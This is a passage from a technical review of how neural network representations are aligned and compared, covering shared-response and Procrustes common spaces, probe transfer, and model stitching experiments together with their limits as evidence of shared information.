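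The proof in the other direction starts from AᵀA = BᵀB. The singular value decomposition of A is U_A ΣVᵀ, where Σ and V can be computed from AᵀA alone. B therefore has the same Σ and V, and only U_B can differ from U_A. Setting S = ΣVᵀ gives a shared representation, with U_A and U_B as the two placements.

In the earlier two-unit example, this construction gives an S with columns (2, 1) and (−2, 1), apart from the arbitrary signs of the axes. These are network A's own activations, so W_A leaves them unchanged, and W_B rotates them by 90 degrees.

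The proposition guarantees that a perfect placement exists when the matrices match, but the alternating fit could still reach a worse one. To check this, Lu and colleagues multiplied one network's activations by each of ten random orthogonal matrices, producing ten artificial networks related by known rotations. SRM aligned them closely on inputs not used for fitting. A conference abstract by Lu, Ramadge and colleagues, *Measuring representational similarity across neural networks*, calls the same approach hyperalignment.

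### Forty image classifiers

For the main experiment, Lu and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks and ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and another ten of each on CIFAR-100. The small networks had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before the output. The researchers then ran all 40 networks on new images, fitted SRM on some of those images and evaluated it on the rest.

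In the last hidden layer of the small networks, the shared representation explained 91 per cent of the variance in activations for CIFAR-10 and 89 per cent for CIFAR-100. It explained less in the earlier layers of those networks and in ResNet-18. Lu and colleagues suggest that early layers and larger networks have more freedom to form different representations. In every setting, the networks matched one another better as training went on.

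The paper concludes that networks trained on the same data have the same geometry. Its results support this well for the last layer of a very small network but less well for ResNet-18, which is closer to the networks people use.

Explained variance also doesn't show whether a classifier trained on one network would work on activations translated from another. It gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, and a classifier may use others. If a classifier uses a direction that accounts for 2 per cent of the variance, a map could lose that direction completely and still explain 91 per cent. Equally, the unexplained 9 per cent might contain nothing the classifier uses. Lu and colleagues did not move a classifier from one network to another, so their experiment doesn't show how much accuracy one would retain.

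### One map per network

In 2026, several groups used generalised Procrustes analysis to align many networks at once, with the average of all the networks as the template. Some call this average a Procrustes barycentre. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* as the central point of a set of shapes, ignoring rotation and overall size.

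*Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which applies the method to the layers of a network, shows that the total squared distance from the systems to their average equals the total squared distance between all pairs of systems, divided by the number of systems. Minimising the total squared distance to the average therefore also minimises the total between pairs.

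The main practical advantage of a common space is that each network needs only one map. Twenty networks form 190 pairs, which require 380 maps if each direction needs its own, whereas a common space requires 20. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-way Representation Alignment* that translations through the common space are also consistent. Translating from network A to network C by way of B gives the same result as translating directly, which separately fitted maps do not guarantee.

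A common space saves the most time when each fit is slow. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) connected seven image encoders to three text encoders without any matched images and captions. Searching for a map between one image encoder and one text encoder took about 36 minutes. When they first pooled the encoders of each type into a common space, one search of about the same length served all 21 combinations. Over five seeds, the separate searches failed in 68 of 105 cases and the pooled search in none. The benefit remained when they built the common spaces with generalised Procrustes analysis or hyperalignment.

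### What a common space gives up

The map from network A to network B through the common space is orthogonal, so it can at best match a Procrustes map fitted directly between A and B on the examples used for fitting. It may do better on new examples, because the other networks help to average out noise.

Achara and colleagues measured this effect with a retrieval task. They used ten language models, each trained on a different language, and sentences from TED talks with their translations. The task was to take a sentence's activation vector from one model and find its translation among the vectors from another. They ran a similar test with photographs and captions, using five image encoders and five text encoders.

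Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, aligned five language models of one to two billion parameters. Four were transformers from different organisations, and the fifth was Mamba, which uses a running state instead of attention to carry information through a text. The researchers reduced each model's activations to their 100 strongest directions and fitted the shared space on 128 short texts. They then took a new text's vector from one model and tested whether the closest of 32 candidate vectors from another model was the one for the same text.

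The table gives retrieval accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Type of direct map | Direct maps | Common space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten languages (Achara and colleagues) | Orthogonal | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| Photographs and captions (Achara and colleagues) | Orthogonal | 60.2 | 60.1 |
| Five language models, final layer (Gabriel and colleagues) | Any linear | 81.6 | 90.7 |
| Five language models, middle layers (Gabriel and colleagues) | Any linear | 56 to 67 | 26 to 40 |

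Going through a common space loses almost nothing when the direct maps are also orthogonal. The large differences in Gabriel and colleagues' results arise because their direct maps could stretch and shear as well as rotate. In the middle layers, the models seem to differ by much more than a rotation, so the orthogonal maps lose a great deal. At the final layer the restriction helps, because an unrestricted map between two layers of 2,048 units has more than four million parameters, and 128 texts are far too few to determine them.

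How well rotations work therefore depends on how similar the networks' geometries already are, and that similarity can vary with the level of detail in the input. In *MOSAIC*, Chanda and Madiraju (2026) compared models that analyse images of tissue samples. In one collection of slides, the average CKA between models was 0.555 at 5× magnification and 0.498 at 20×, which shows finer detail.

Achara and colleagues also tested methods that allow some distortion. Generalised canonical correlation analysis, which extends CCA to many systems, raised accuracy on the ten languages from 43.3 to 48.7 per cent. Their own method reached 50.3 per cent. It keeps the orthogonal maps but adds a small nonlinear network, shared by all the models, that moves each item's vectors towards their average direction. This correction helps only when the average is reliable, and it made the results worse in a test with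 two poorly matched models.

The examples used to fit a common space for networks limit it, just as the choice of film limits hyperalignment. Gabriel and colleagues first fitted their space on eight kinds of English prose. Among kinds of text left out of the fit, it matched commands and lists with 90 per cent accuracy but mathematical expressions with only 30 per cent, where chance was 10. Adding code and other languages to the fit raised accuracy on those categories from 45 to 84 per cent and lowered it by two percentage points on the original eight.

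### Agreement on single items

A common space can also show which inputs different networks represent similarly. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, aligned 21 image classifiers in one space and 12 language models in another. They first checked the spaces by retrieval, which found the right match for 64 to 87 per cent of 5,000 new images, depending on the classifier, and for 55 to 97 per cent of 300 new sentences, depending on the language model. Chance was well below 1 per cent in both tests.

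The match was much looser than these figures suggest. For a given coordinate of the common space, the average correlation between models across items was only 0.35 to 0.58. Retrieval can still succeed because it uses every coordinate and only requires the right item to be closer than the others. A probe depends on its own direction carrying over, so high retrieval accuracy doesn't guarantee high retention.

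Saha and colleagues scored each item by the average similarity between the vectors that different models gave it. Scores were highest for typical, uncluttered images and predictable sentences. Convolutional networks and transformers gave similar scores, but untrained networks gave largely unrelated scores for images, so the agreement seems to come mostly from learning. The scores did not track how memorable or recognisable people found the images.

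Hosseini and colleagues used the distance from the average instead. They aligned four large vision transformers on 1,024 images from Wikipedia, then compared the models' geometry with that of language models reading the captions. The similarity to language models was up to twice as high for the images on which the vision models agreed most as for those on which they agreed least. To check that the level of agreement was a property of the images, they left out each vision model in turn and used the other three to predict how far it would fall from their average. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.43, which shows a real but modest shared tendency.

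Saha and colleagues also put image and language models into one space, using 800 photographs with captions, and tested it on 200 new pairs. Given a caption, the right image ranked first 54.0 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for CLIP, a model trained from the start on paired images and text. Given an image, the right caption ranked first 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 58.0 per cent for CLIP. Two of the models had been trained only on images and two only on text, so a rotation was enough to reveal much common structure.

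### Probes in a common space

Of these studies, Achara and colleagues' provides the most direct test of a readout. They trained linear probes to classify CIFAR-100 images from one model's activations, then ran them on another model's translated activations. They started with ten models in a common space and added ten more one at a time, fitting only the new model's map each time. With all 20 models in the space, transferred probes had an average accuracy of 62.6 per cent. Refitting the whole space after each addition would have raised this by only about 0.2 percentage points on average. The space is therefore easy to extend, but these are raw accuracies, so they don't show how much accuracy each probe lost in translation.

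Adding other models to the common space can also improve transfer between two models that match poorly. Achara and colleagues weakened the match between two models by replacing 85 per cent of the training images with edge drawings. A direct map between them worked badly, but transferred probes became steadily more accurate as the researchers added normally trained models to the common space.

Small advantages over direct maps call for more caution. When the shared space contained only two models, it still beat the direct map by two points with half the images replaced and by four points with three quarters replaced. With two models, both methods minimise the same quantity, so this gain can't come from the influence of other models. It probably comes from details of how the researchers implemented the two fits.

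Gabriel and colleagues found another way a readout can mislead. A text's position in their common space seemed to predict whether Pythia, one of the five models, would answer it correctly, mainly because the position reflected the type of question, and Pythia had failed every arithmetic question and passed most of the factual ones. Among factual questions alone, they detected no signal, although Pythia made so few mistakes on them that a weak signal could have gone unnoticed.

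## How does a stitching layer join two networks, and how much accuracy is lost?

The probes that Achara and colleagues moved between networks are small readouts, each a single linear step. Model stitching uses a much larger readout, the upper layers of a network. A small map, called the stitching layer, converts the output of one network's lower layers into input for another network's upper layers. The first network is the sender and the second is the receiver. If the combined network still gives correct answers, the receiver's upper layers can use what the sender computed.

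### Building a stitched network

The construction has four steps:

1. Take two trained networks and freeze them, so that none of their weights can change.
2. Cut each network at a chosen layer. Keep the sender's lower half, R, and the receiver's upper half, T.
3. Insert a stitching layer, S, between them. Its weights are the only ones to fit.
4. Run new inputs through the combined network, F(x) = T(S(R(x))), and measure its accuracy.

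The stitching layer has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Most researchers use an affine map, but in a convolutional network an unrestricted one has too many weights. These networks arrange their activations in a grid of positions over the image, with one number per channel at each position. A layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid holds 65,536 numbers, so an unrestricted affine map between two such layers would have more than four billion weights. A 1×1 convolution needs only 4,096, because it applies the same 64-by-64 matrix at every position. It can mix channels but can't move information from one part of the image to another.

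Transformers hold one activation vector for each token, which is a piece of text or a patch of an image. The equivalent stitching layer for a transformer is a token-wise linear map, which multiplies every token's vector by the same matrix.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used both kinds of map. They point out that shuffling the positions in the grid would leave a CKA score unchanged, even though it destroys the image's layout. Stitching would detect the shuffle, because a 1×1 convolution can't undo it. They also tried larger convolutions, up to 9×9, which combine neighbouring positions, and the error barely changed.

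### The stitching penalty

Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as the lowest error that the stitched network can reach with any permitted map, minus the receiver's own error. They fit the map on training data and measure the penalty on test data. Training may not find the best map, so the true penalty could be smaller than the measured one. A penalty of zero means that the receiver is as accurate with the sender's lower layers as with its own, and a negative penalty means that it is more accurate with the sender's.

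Retention can be calculated from the penalty. If the receiver is 95 per cent accurate on a task with ten equally common classes, a penalty of 3 percentage points leaves 92 per cent. Chance is 10 per cent, so the stitched network keeps 82 of the receiver's 85 points above chance, a retention of about 96 per cent.

In this test, the receiver's upper half is a fixed, multilayer nonlinear readout. Bansal and colleagues prefer it to a linear probe for studying early layers, where the classes are not yet linearly separable, so a probe would do badly even on good activations. They also reject retraining the whole upper half, because in their tests this could fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one.

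Almudévar and Ortega interpret the penalty in terms of information. They prove that fitting the map to reduce the usual classification loss also minimises a measure of the information about the label that the receiver's activations contain but the permitted maps cannot extract from the sender's activations.

### Two ways to fit the map

Csiszárik and colleagues distinguish two ways to fit a stitching layer. Direct matching makes the translated activations resemble the receiver's own. With the sender's activations in A and the receiver's in B, it minimises the same squared differences between AM and B as Procrustes alignment does. The three main versions allow different kinds of matrix M, and each has an exact formula:

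- **Least squares** allows any linear map. The solution is M = A⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which stands in for the inverse when A has none.
- **Orthogonal matching** is Procrustes alignment itself.
- **Reduced-rank matching** allows only k independent output directions. It starts from the least-squares solution and keeps the k directions with the largest singular values in the translated activations.

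Task-loss matching trains S using only the final answers, without reference to the receiver's own activations. It minimises the sum over examples of L(T(S(R(xᵢ))), yᵢ), where L is the loss and yᵢ is the target answer. Gradient descent adjusts S using gradients passed back from the output through the frozen upper half. The target can be the correct label or the receiver's own output for that input. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the two targets gave very similar results, but *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) reports cases where they behave differently.

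Direct matching and task-loss matching can preserve different information. Suppose the receiver's first unit takes the values −10 and 10 but has no effect on the answer, while its second unit takes the values −1 and 1 and determines the answer. The two units vary independently, and the sender carries both signals. If the map can keep only one direction, direct matching keeps the first unit, because it accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, and the receiver's accuracy falls to chance. Task-loss matching keeps the second unit, and the receiver gets every answer right.

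### The first stitched networks

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers and called the hybrid networks "Franken-CNNs". The receiver was AlexNet, an early deep image classifier with an error of 43 per cent on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One sender was also trained on ImageNet, another on Places, a collection of scenes, and a third on both. Connecting the halves without a map gave an error above 99 per cent. Lenc and Vedaldi then fitted maps by task-loss matching on ImageNet photographs.

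The table gives the resulting penalties in percentage points.

| Convolutional layer at the cut | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 22 | 9 |

Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that the first layers compute general-purpose features and that later layers are more specific to the task. Even in the worst case, the stitched network was 35 per cent accurate, compared with 57 per cent for AlexNet, so it kept about 61 per cent of AlexNet's accuracy.

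Bansal and colleagues extended the test to newer architectures. They trained pairs of networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10, including ResNets of several sizes and a vision transformer, and stitched each pair at many layers. Stitching lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. The results were similar when the two networks in a pair were trained on separate sets of images.

They also stitched networks that had learned in different ways. Self-supervised networks learn features from images without labels, and a simple classifier used those features here. On ImageNet, the penalty was at most about 5 percentage points when three such networks served as senders for an ordinary classifier. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, the penalty never exceeded 3 points, although CKA scores between the same networks fell as low as 0.35 at some layers.

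To check that the stitching layer wasn't learning the task itself, the researchers used an untrained network as the sender. The accuracy loss was large when they joined the networks at late layers, as expected if the stitching layer is too weak to make up for a poor sender. The loss was small at early layers, because the receiver can work from almost any early features. A successful stitch near the input is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

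Bansal and colleagues trained sender networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images, then stitched the lower layers of each into a receiver trained on 10,000. Layers from the sender trained on 25,000 images reduced the receiver's error. The stitching layer can't explain the differences between senders, because a new one was fitted for each. The amount of training data mattered most in the middle layers and very little in the first few. Wider senders also improved narrower receivers, but narrower senders didn't improve wider receivers.

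### Stitching connectivity

Bansal and colleagues call two networks with the same architecture stitching-connected if stitching them at every layer gives a low penalty. Replacing the first layer of network B with A's, then the first two, and so on, produces a series of hybrids that starts at B and ends at A. If the networks are stitching-connected, every hybrid performs about as well as the originals. When the stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution, it can be merged into a neighbouring layer, so the hybrids keep the original architecture.

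The researchers conjecture that almost any two networks trained by the same procedure, with different seeds and different samples of the same data, are stitching-connected. This isn't guaranteed, because many weight settings fit the training data and they could compute the answers in incompatible ways. If the conjecture is right, ordinary training tends to find solutions whose parts can be swapped with only a simple map to connect them.

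Two trained networks have a related property, mode connectivity, if their weights can change gradually from one set to the other without the loss rising much along the way. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) presents an algorithm that reliably finds such paths between networks trained from different seeds, and suggests that they may always exist. Stitching connectivity gives only a series of separate steps, but each step tests a readout directly. The evidence for stitching connectivity is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of networks for each of several architectures on small images, so it doesn't show that the property holds for "almost any two networks".

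### Why direct matching falls behind

Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two ways of fitting the stitching layer on three convolutional networks, each trained from different seeds. They report relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's, without subtracting chance accuracy.

On ResNet-20, task-loss matching recovered almost all the accuracy at most layers. Its lowest relative accuracy was 80 per cent, after the first convolutional layer. Least squares did fairly well across the four middle blocks of ResNet-20 and at almost every layer of a simpler ten-layer network, but accuracy fell sharply at several other layers. Orthogonal matching did as well as least squares in later layers.

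Restricting the map widened the gap between the two matching methods. For example, when the researchers pushed about 97 per cent of the map's weights to zero, relative accuracy was 77 per cent for task-loss matching and 12 per cent for direct matching.

Task-loss training worked most reliably when it started from the least-squares solution. From there, training improved the answers but moved the translated activations slightly further from the receiver's own, because least squares had already brought them as close as a linear map could. The answers improved because training reduced the errors that the receiver was sensitive to, while allowing larger errors elsewhere.

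Lenc and Vedaldi found a similar trade-off earlier, in maps that undo the effect of turning an image upside down. From the third convolutional layer onwards, maps fitted on the task loss gave more accurate classification, while maps fitted directly to the activations reproduced them more closely.

A receiver can also stay accurate when given activations quite unlike its own. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself, starting with a map that changed nothing, and trained the map to lower the CKA similarity score while keeping the answers correct. The score fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that a measure closely related to CKA can set an upper limit on the error after stitching, so high similarity can guarantee a small error. The two results are compatible because the error can also be small when similarity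 is low.

Task-loss matching is the better choice for someone who only wants a working classifier. But probes and steering directions depend on where the receiver normally places information, and a map trained for one set of answers may put activations in places where the receiver's upper half still works but a probe gives meaningless scores. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding of this kind from *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), that task-loss matching can give the receiver activations outside its normal range. This also makes it hard to treat a successful stitch as evidence that two networks are similar.

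Task-loss matching is also closer to retraining. It adjusts the stitching layer's weights to reduce errors on the task, so some of the final accuracy may come from what the layer has learned about the task. Direct matching, like hyperalignment, doesn't use the task, so if a directly matched stitch works, its accuracy comes from the two frozen networks.

Athanasiadis and colleagues consider task-loss matching too lenient and direct matching too strict, since direct matching penalises errors that would not affect later layers. As a compromise, they propose matching the receiver's activations at the cut and at every later layer except the output layer.

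### Large vision models

The early experiments paired networks trained on the same or similar data. Mai and colleagues used large vision transformers trained on different data for different purposes, including DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP2, which learned from images with text. They stitched the models at six of their 24 layers and tested them on satellite photographs in 62 categories. Their stitching layer was usually a small two-layer network with a nonlinear step between the layers, so it could do more than an affine map.

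At first, stitching did badly near the input. When DINOv2 was stitched into SigLIP2 after layer 2, a stitching layer trained on the task loss reached only 25.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.5 per cent for a linear classifier on SigLIP2's own final activations. Training the layer to match SigLIP2's activations at the cut left only tiny differences there, but SigLIP2's frozen layers amplified them into large differences in the final activations.

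The solution was to match the receiver's final activations first and then train on the task loss. This raised accuracy at layer 2 to 51.7 per cent, and accuracy at layer 22 was 71.8 per cent. A linear stitching layer trained the same way reached only 26.1 per cent at layer 2 but 69.6 per cent at layer 22. From DINOv2 to SigLIP2, a linear map was therefore nearly enough for late layers but not for early ones. In the opposite direction, a linear map did almost as well as the nonlinear one even at layer 2.

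The stitched model's 71.8 per cent is well above SigLIP2's own 53.5, but most of the gain comes from training the added layer. Mai and colleagues checked this by inserting the same trainable layer into each network alone. At layer 22, SigLIP2 stitched to itself reached 68.9 per cent and DINOv2 stitched to itself reached 69.9. Combining the two models therefore added about two or three percentage points. With only 1,612 test images, one such difference could be partly chance, but models stitched from two networks also beat the self-stitched controls on two other classification datasets and at labelling every pixel in an image.

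The control also helps to explain why stitching at early layers was difficult. DINOv2 stitched to itself at layer 6 reached 41.5 per cent accuracy, below the 46.7 per cent of a linear classifier on the intact model. A map that left the activations unchanged would have avoided that loss, so the difficulty was at least partly in training the map. Low accuracy at an early layer therefore doesn't prove that two models are incompatible.

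The sender's quality mattered more than the receiver's, because a receiver can't recover information that the sender has discarded. Accuracy at layer 22 was 71.9 per cent with SigLIP2 as the sender and the older CLIP model as the receiver, and 62.9 per cent with the roles reversed.

The closest test of translation without retraining fitted the stitching layer on 1.1 million general images by matching final activations, without using the task loss. A new linear classifier on the stitched model then reached 53.8 per cent accuracy on satellite images, compared with 54.7 per cent when the layer had been fitted on satellite images. The layer therefore works beyond the data used to fit it, but the test doesn't show whether a classifier already fitted on the receiving network would also work on the stitched model.

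### Perception updates in a driving system

In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026), Li, Xiao and colleagues stitched networks for self-driving cars. A perception network turns camera and laser data into activations, and a separate policy network uses those activations to drive. The researchers replaced the perception network, kept the policy frozen and measured how well the system drove in a simulated right turn into heavy traffic. The original system scored 98.6 out of 100.

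The table gives driving scores, with the percentage of the original score in brackets.

| Change to the perception network | No map | Least squares | Trained 1×1 convolution | Policy retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | 34.9 (35) | 96.0 (97) | 98.5 (100) | 99.1 (101) |
| Different sensors | 15.3 (16) | 43.8 (44) | 91.2 (93) | 97.6 (99) |
| Trained on real streets instead of a simulator | 34.8 (35) | 35.6 (36) | 89.9 (91) | 35.1 (36) |

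When only the random seed differed, the early finding held even with direct matching, which needed 2,048 paired examples and about a minute of computing. When the sensors or training data also differed, direct matching lost most of the performance.

Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that larger changes need a more expressive map than a linear one, because a trained 1×1 convolution with normalisation is an affine map. The two stitching layers were also fitted differently and translated different activations, and either difference could explain the result.

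The trained convolution provides some evidence that a translation fitted for one readout can serve another. It was trained with the receiver's perception decoder, which predicts a labelled map of the scene, and the driving policy also worked on the translated activations. Both readouts depend on much the same information about roads and vehicles, which probably helped.

### Speech and the limits of a fitted map

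A single linear layer can also connect networks that handle different kinds of data. In *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026), Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues joined the frozen encoder of Whisper-Small, a speech recogniser, to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a frozen language model. They trained one matrix, with normalisation before and after it, on a collection of recordings of people reading aloud. The stitched system got 2.98 per cent of words wrong on clear recordings, against 4.05 per cent for Whisper's own decoder. The comparison favours the stitched system, because Whisper's decoder had no extra training on this collection.

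The team also tested direct matching by replacing part of Gemma's input vocabulary with translated vectors from another language model, Qwen3-4B. Least squares and orthogonal matching both found the right word among the translated vectors about 98 per cent of the time. But on a test of everyday physical reasoning where chance is 50 per cent, Gemma scored 77.5 per cent with the least-squares vectors and 53.9 with the orthogonal ones, compared with 78.7 for the original model. Least squares therefore kept 96 per cent of the original model's margin over chance, while orthogonal matching kept 13 per cent. Both sets of vectors had the same average length as Gemma's own, so overall scale doesn't explain the difference.

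The researchers also tried to move a trained speech connection from one language model to another through a second linear map. This worked when they fitted the second map on the connection's own outputs, and the best pair of models had an error of 3.22 per cent. When they fitted it only on vocabulary or text, none of 628,167 transcriptions had an error below 50 per cent. Maps fitted on one speech encoder's outputs failed completely in 14 of 16 tests on another encoder's outputs, but a map fitted on both encoders' outputs worked for both.

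## Does a successful stitch show that two networks hold the same information?

When a stitched network performs well, researchers often conclude that the two networks represent the same things about their inputs. They argue that the receiver's upper layers could not work on the sender's activations unless those activations held the same information as the receiver's own. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) took the cautious view that representations which serve similar purposes must "in some sense" encode similar information. Researchers still make this inference. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) stitches networks that predict how an environment will change, and treats success at planning as evidence that they share structure.

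But several groups have found successful stitches between layers and networks that clearly differ.

### Successful stitches between distant layers

Hernandez and colleagues trained 16 small ResNets, with 10 to 18 layers each, on CIFAR-10. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining every block of layers in the sender to every block in the receiver. Accuracy was high whenever the sender's layer was at the same relative depth as the receiver's or later, although they had expected each layer to work only in place of one or two layers at about the same depth. The output of a sender's last block could even replace the output of a receiver's first block. Untrained senders gave low accuracy except at a few points near the input, so the stitching layer wasn't simply learning the task.

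One possible and harmless explanation is that a classifier gradually discards detail until little more than the class remains. The stitch only has to pass on the class, so a late layer works well as the sender. The alternative, which Hernandez and colleagues call the hacking hypothesis, is that the map produces activations that are unlike the receiver's own but still lead to the right answers.

To test for hacking, they measured how far the translated activations were from the receiver's own. For comparison, they trained a second map to make that distance as small as possible. The map trained on the task usually produced activations further from the receiver's, but the difference was too small to settle whether hacking had occurred.

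### Activations outside the receiver's normal range

Balogh and Jelasity found stronger evidence of hacking in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then stitched each layer to every layer of the same network, including itself. A reasonable similarity measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Direct matching, which fits the map to the receiver's activations, gave this result for every layer. Task-loss matching, which fits the map to the correct answers, gave it for only 51 of the 80 ResNet layers (64 per cent) and 29 of the 120 transformer layers (24 per cent).

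They also tested whether each method could match a layer to the corresponding layer in a network trained from another seed. The table gives the percentage of layers each method matched correctly.

| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Other seed, ResNet-18 | Other seed, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Task-loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
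| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |

Near-ties probably account for some of task-loss matching's failures. If many layers give almost full accuracy, small chance differences in training decide which one ranks first. Even so, a measure that can't distinguish a layer from distant ones is a poor guide to what the layer contains. Every task-loss map also started from the direct-matching solution. For a layer stitched to itself, that solution is the identity map, which is already perfect, so training moved the map away from it.

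Balogh and Jelasity suspected that training pushed the activations outside the receiver's normal range. For each layer, they trained a detector network to distinguish the receiver's activations on CIFAR-10 images from its activations on unrelated images. They measured how well the detector separated translated activations from the receiver's own, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is complete separation.

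Although the stitched networks were usually very accurate after task-loss matching, most scores were close to 1. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. With direct matching, the stitched network was accurate only when the detector classified the translated activations as normal.

An unusual activation isn't necessarily misleading, however. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls a departure from the normal range harmless if it lies along directions that later layers ignore, and pernicious if it activates pathways that normal inputs leave inactive. The detectors can't distinguish these cases. They show that maps trained on task loss often fail to reproduce the receiver's activations, but not how the receiver still reaches the right answer.

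### Colour patches, random noise and birdsong

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched networks that they had deliberately trained on different information. They began with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In one set of images, each digit had its own background colour, so either shape or colour was enough to identify it. The receiver had learned from digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it had to rely on shape. The sender had learned from plain patches of colour with no digits.

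The stitched network was 99.9 per cent accurate on the images with matching colours, and the receiver alone was 97.8 per cent accurate. This result isn't conclusive, because the images still contained digits, and some information about their shapes could have passed through the sender's layers even though the sender had never learned to use it.

Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits. They trained and tested a new stitch on plain colour patches, with red labelled "0", green labelled "1" and so on, using a receiver trained on greyscale digits. The receiver was 99.0 per cent accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100 per cent accurate on the patches wherever they made the cut. An untrained sender also reached 100 per cent, because plain colours remain easy to separate after passing through random layers.

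They then chose a random vector for each class, made thousands of noisy copies of it and fed these into the stitching layer in place of the sender's activations. The table compares the accuracy (%) of the stitched networks with that of the receivers on their own tasks, except in the first row, where both figures are for the images used for the stitch.

| Sender | Receiver | Images or data used for the stitch | Receiver alone | Stitched |
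|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches | Digits, random colours | Digits with matching colours | 97.8 | 99.9 (first cut) |
| Colour patches | Greyscale digits | Colour patches | 99.0 | 100 (every cut) |
| Clustered noise | ImageNet photographs | Clustered noise | 76.1 | 100 (last three cuts) |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Ten birds' songs | Photographs | 78.0 | 88.4 (last cut) |

Another experiment used only one network and one set of images. Smith and colleagues cut a digit recogniser in two and rejoined it with a stitch, which they trained to make the network label each digit as the next one. This worked well when the cut was at a later layer. The network's activations for a 0 and a 1 must differ, or it could not distinguish the digits. Yet the stitch turned the activations for a 0 into activations that the upper layers classified as a 1.

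### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the sender's activations form a separate cluster for each class. The map can then move each cluster to a region that the receiver labels correctly, regardless of why the sender grouped the inputs that way.

Suppose a sending network with two units represents red patches near (3, 0) and green patches near (0, 3). The receiving network outputs "0" for activations near (−1, 2) and "1" for activations near (−1, −2). A linear map that takes (1, 0) to (−1/3, 2/3) and (0, 1) to (−1/3, −2/3) sends red to "0" and green to "1". A map with those two destinations swapped sends red to "1" and green to "0" just as accurately, so the stitch can succeed even if neither pairing existed before the researchers fitted the map.

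The same thing is possible with more classes if the layer has enough dimensions. An affine map can send ten cluster centres to any ten points if the centres span nine dimensions, which random centres in a large layer almost certainly do. In a layer of 512 units, placing ten centres exactly imposes 5,120 equations on a map with 262,656 free parameters. Directly matching the activations for 5,000 images would impose about 2.6 million equations. Task-loss matching is easier than placing the centres exactly, since each cluster only has to reach the right region.

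The clusters must also be tight enough to stay in that region after the map moves them. Smith and colleagues tested this by spreading the noise more widely around each centre. As the radius increased from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy with a digit recogniser fell from 99.7 to 96.0 per cent. The fall is small but in the predicted direction.

Clustering also explains much of what Hernandez and colleagues found. Classifiers tend to group activations by class in their last layers, so activations from those layers work well even when stitched into another network near its input.

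Some stitches do fail. With clustered noise, accuracy was below 5 per cent at the first two cuts of the ImageNet classifier. The limits of a 1×1 convolution may explain this, though Smith and colleagues suggest longer training might have helped. They also tried a sender trained on photographs with altered textures. It reached at most 49.2 per cent accuracy when stitched into an ordinary ImageNet classifier, against the classifier's own 76.1 per cent. The sender was only 56.2 per cent accurate on its own task, so its clusters were probably poor.

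### When the stitch has a different task

Except for the first row of the table, these results come from stitches trained on a different task from the receiver's. Bansal and colleagues trained and tested their stitches on the task that both networks had learned. A defender of their approach can therefore reply that the stitch learned to pair red with "0" from its training labels, and that this doesn't happen in an ordinary stitching experiment.

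The reply is right that the 100 per cent result for colour patches is not a direct counterexample to a claim about two networks that share a task. But the result does show that a stitching layer can create a correspondence between unrelated categories. High accuracy alone therefore can't show that a correspondence existed before stitching, even when the networks share a task.

The experiment with matching colours uses the ordinary set-up, and the dispute over it is partly about the word "information". If every 3 has the same background colour, that colour is information about the digit. Both networks can identify the digit, one from the colour and the other from the shape, but only the network that uses shape will still be right when the colours no longer match the digits.

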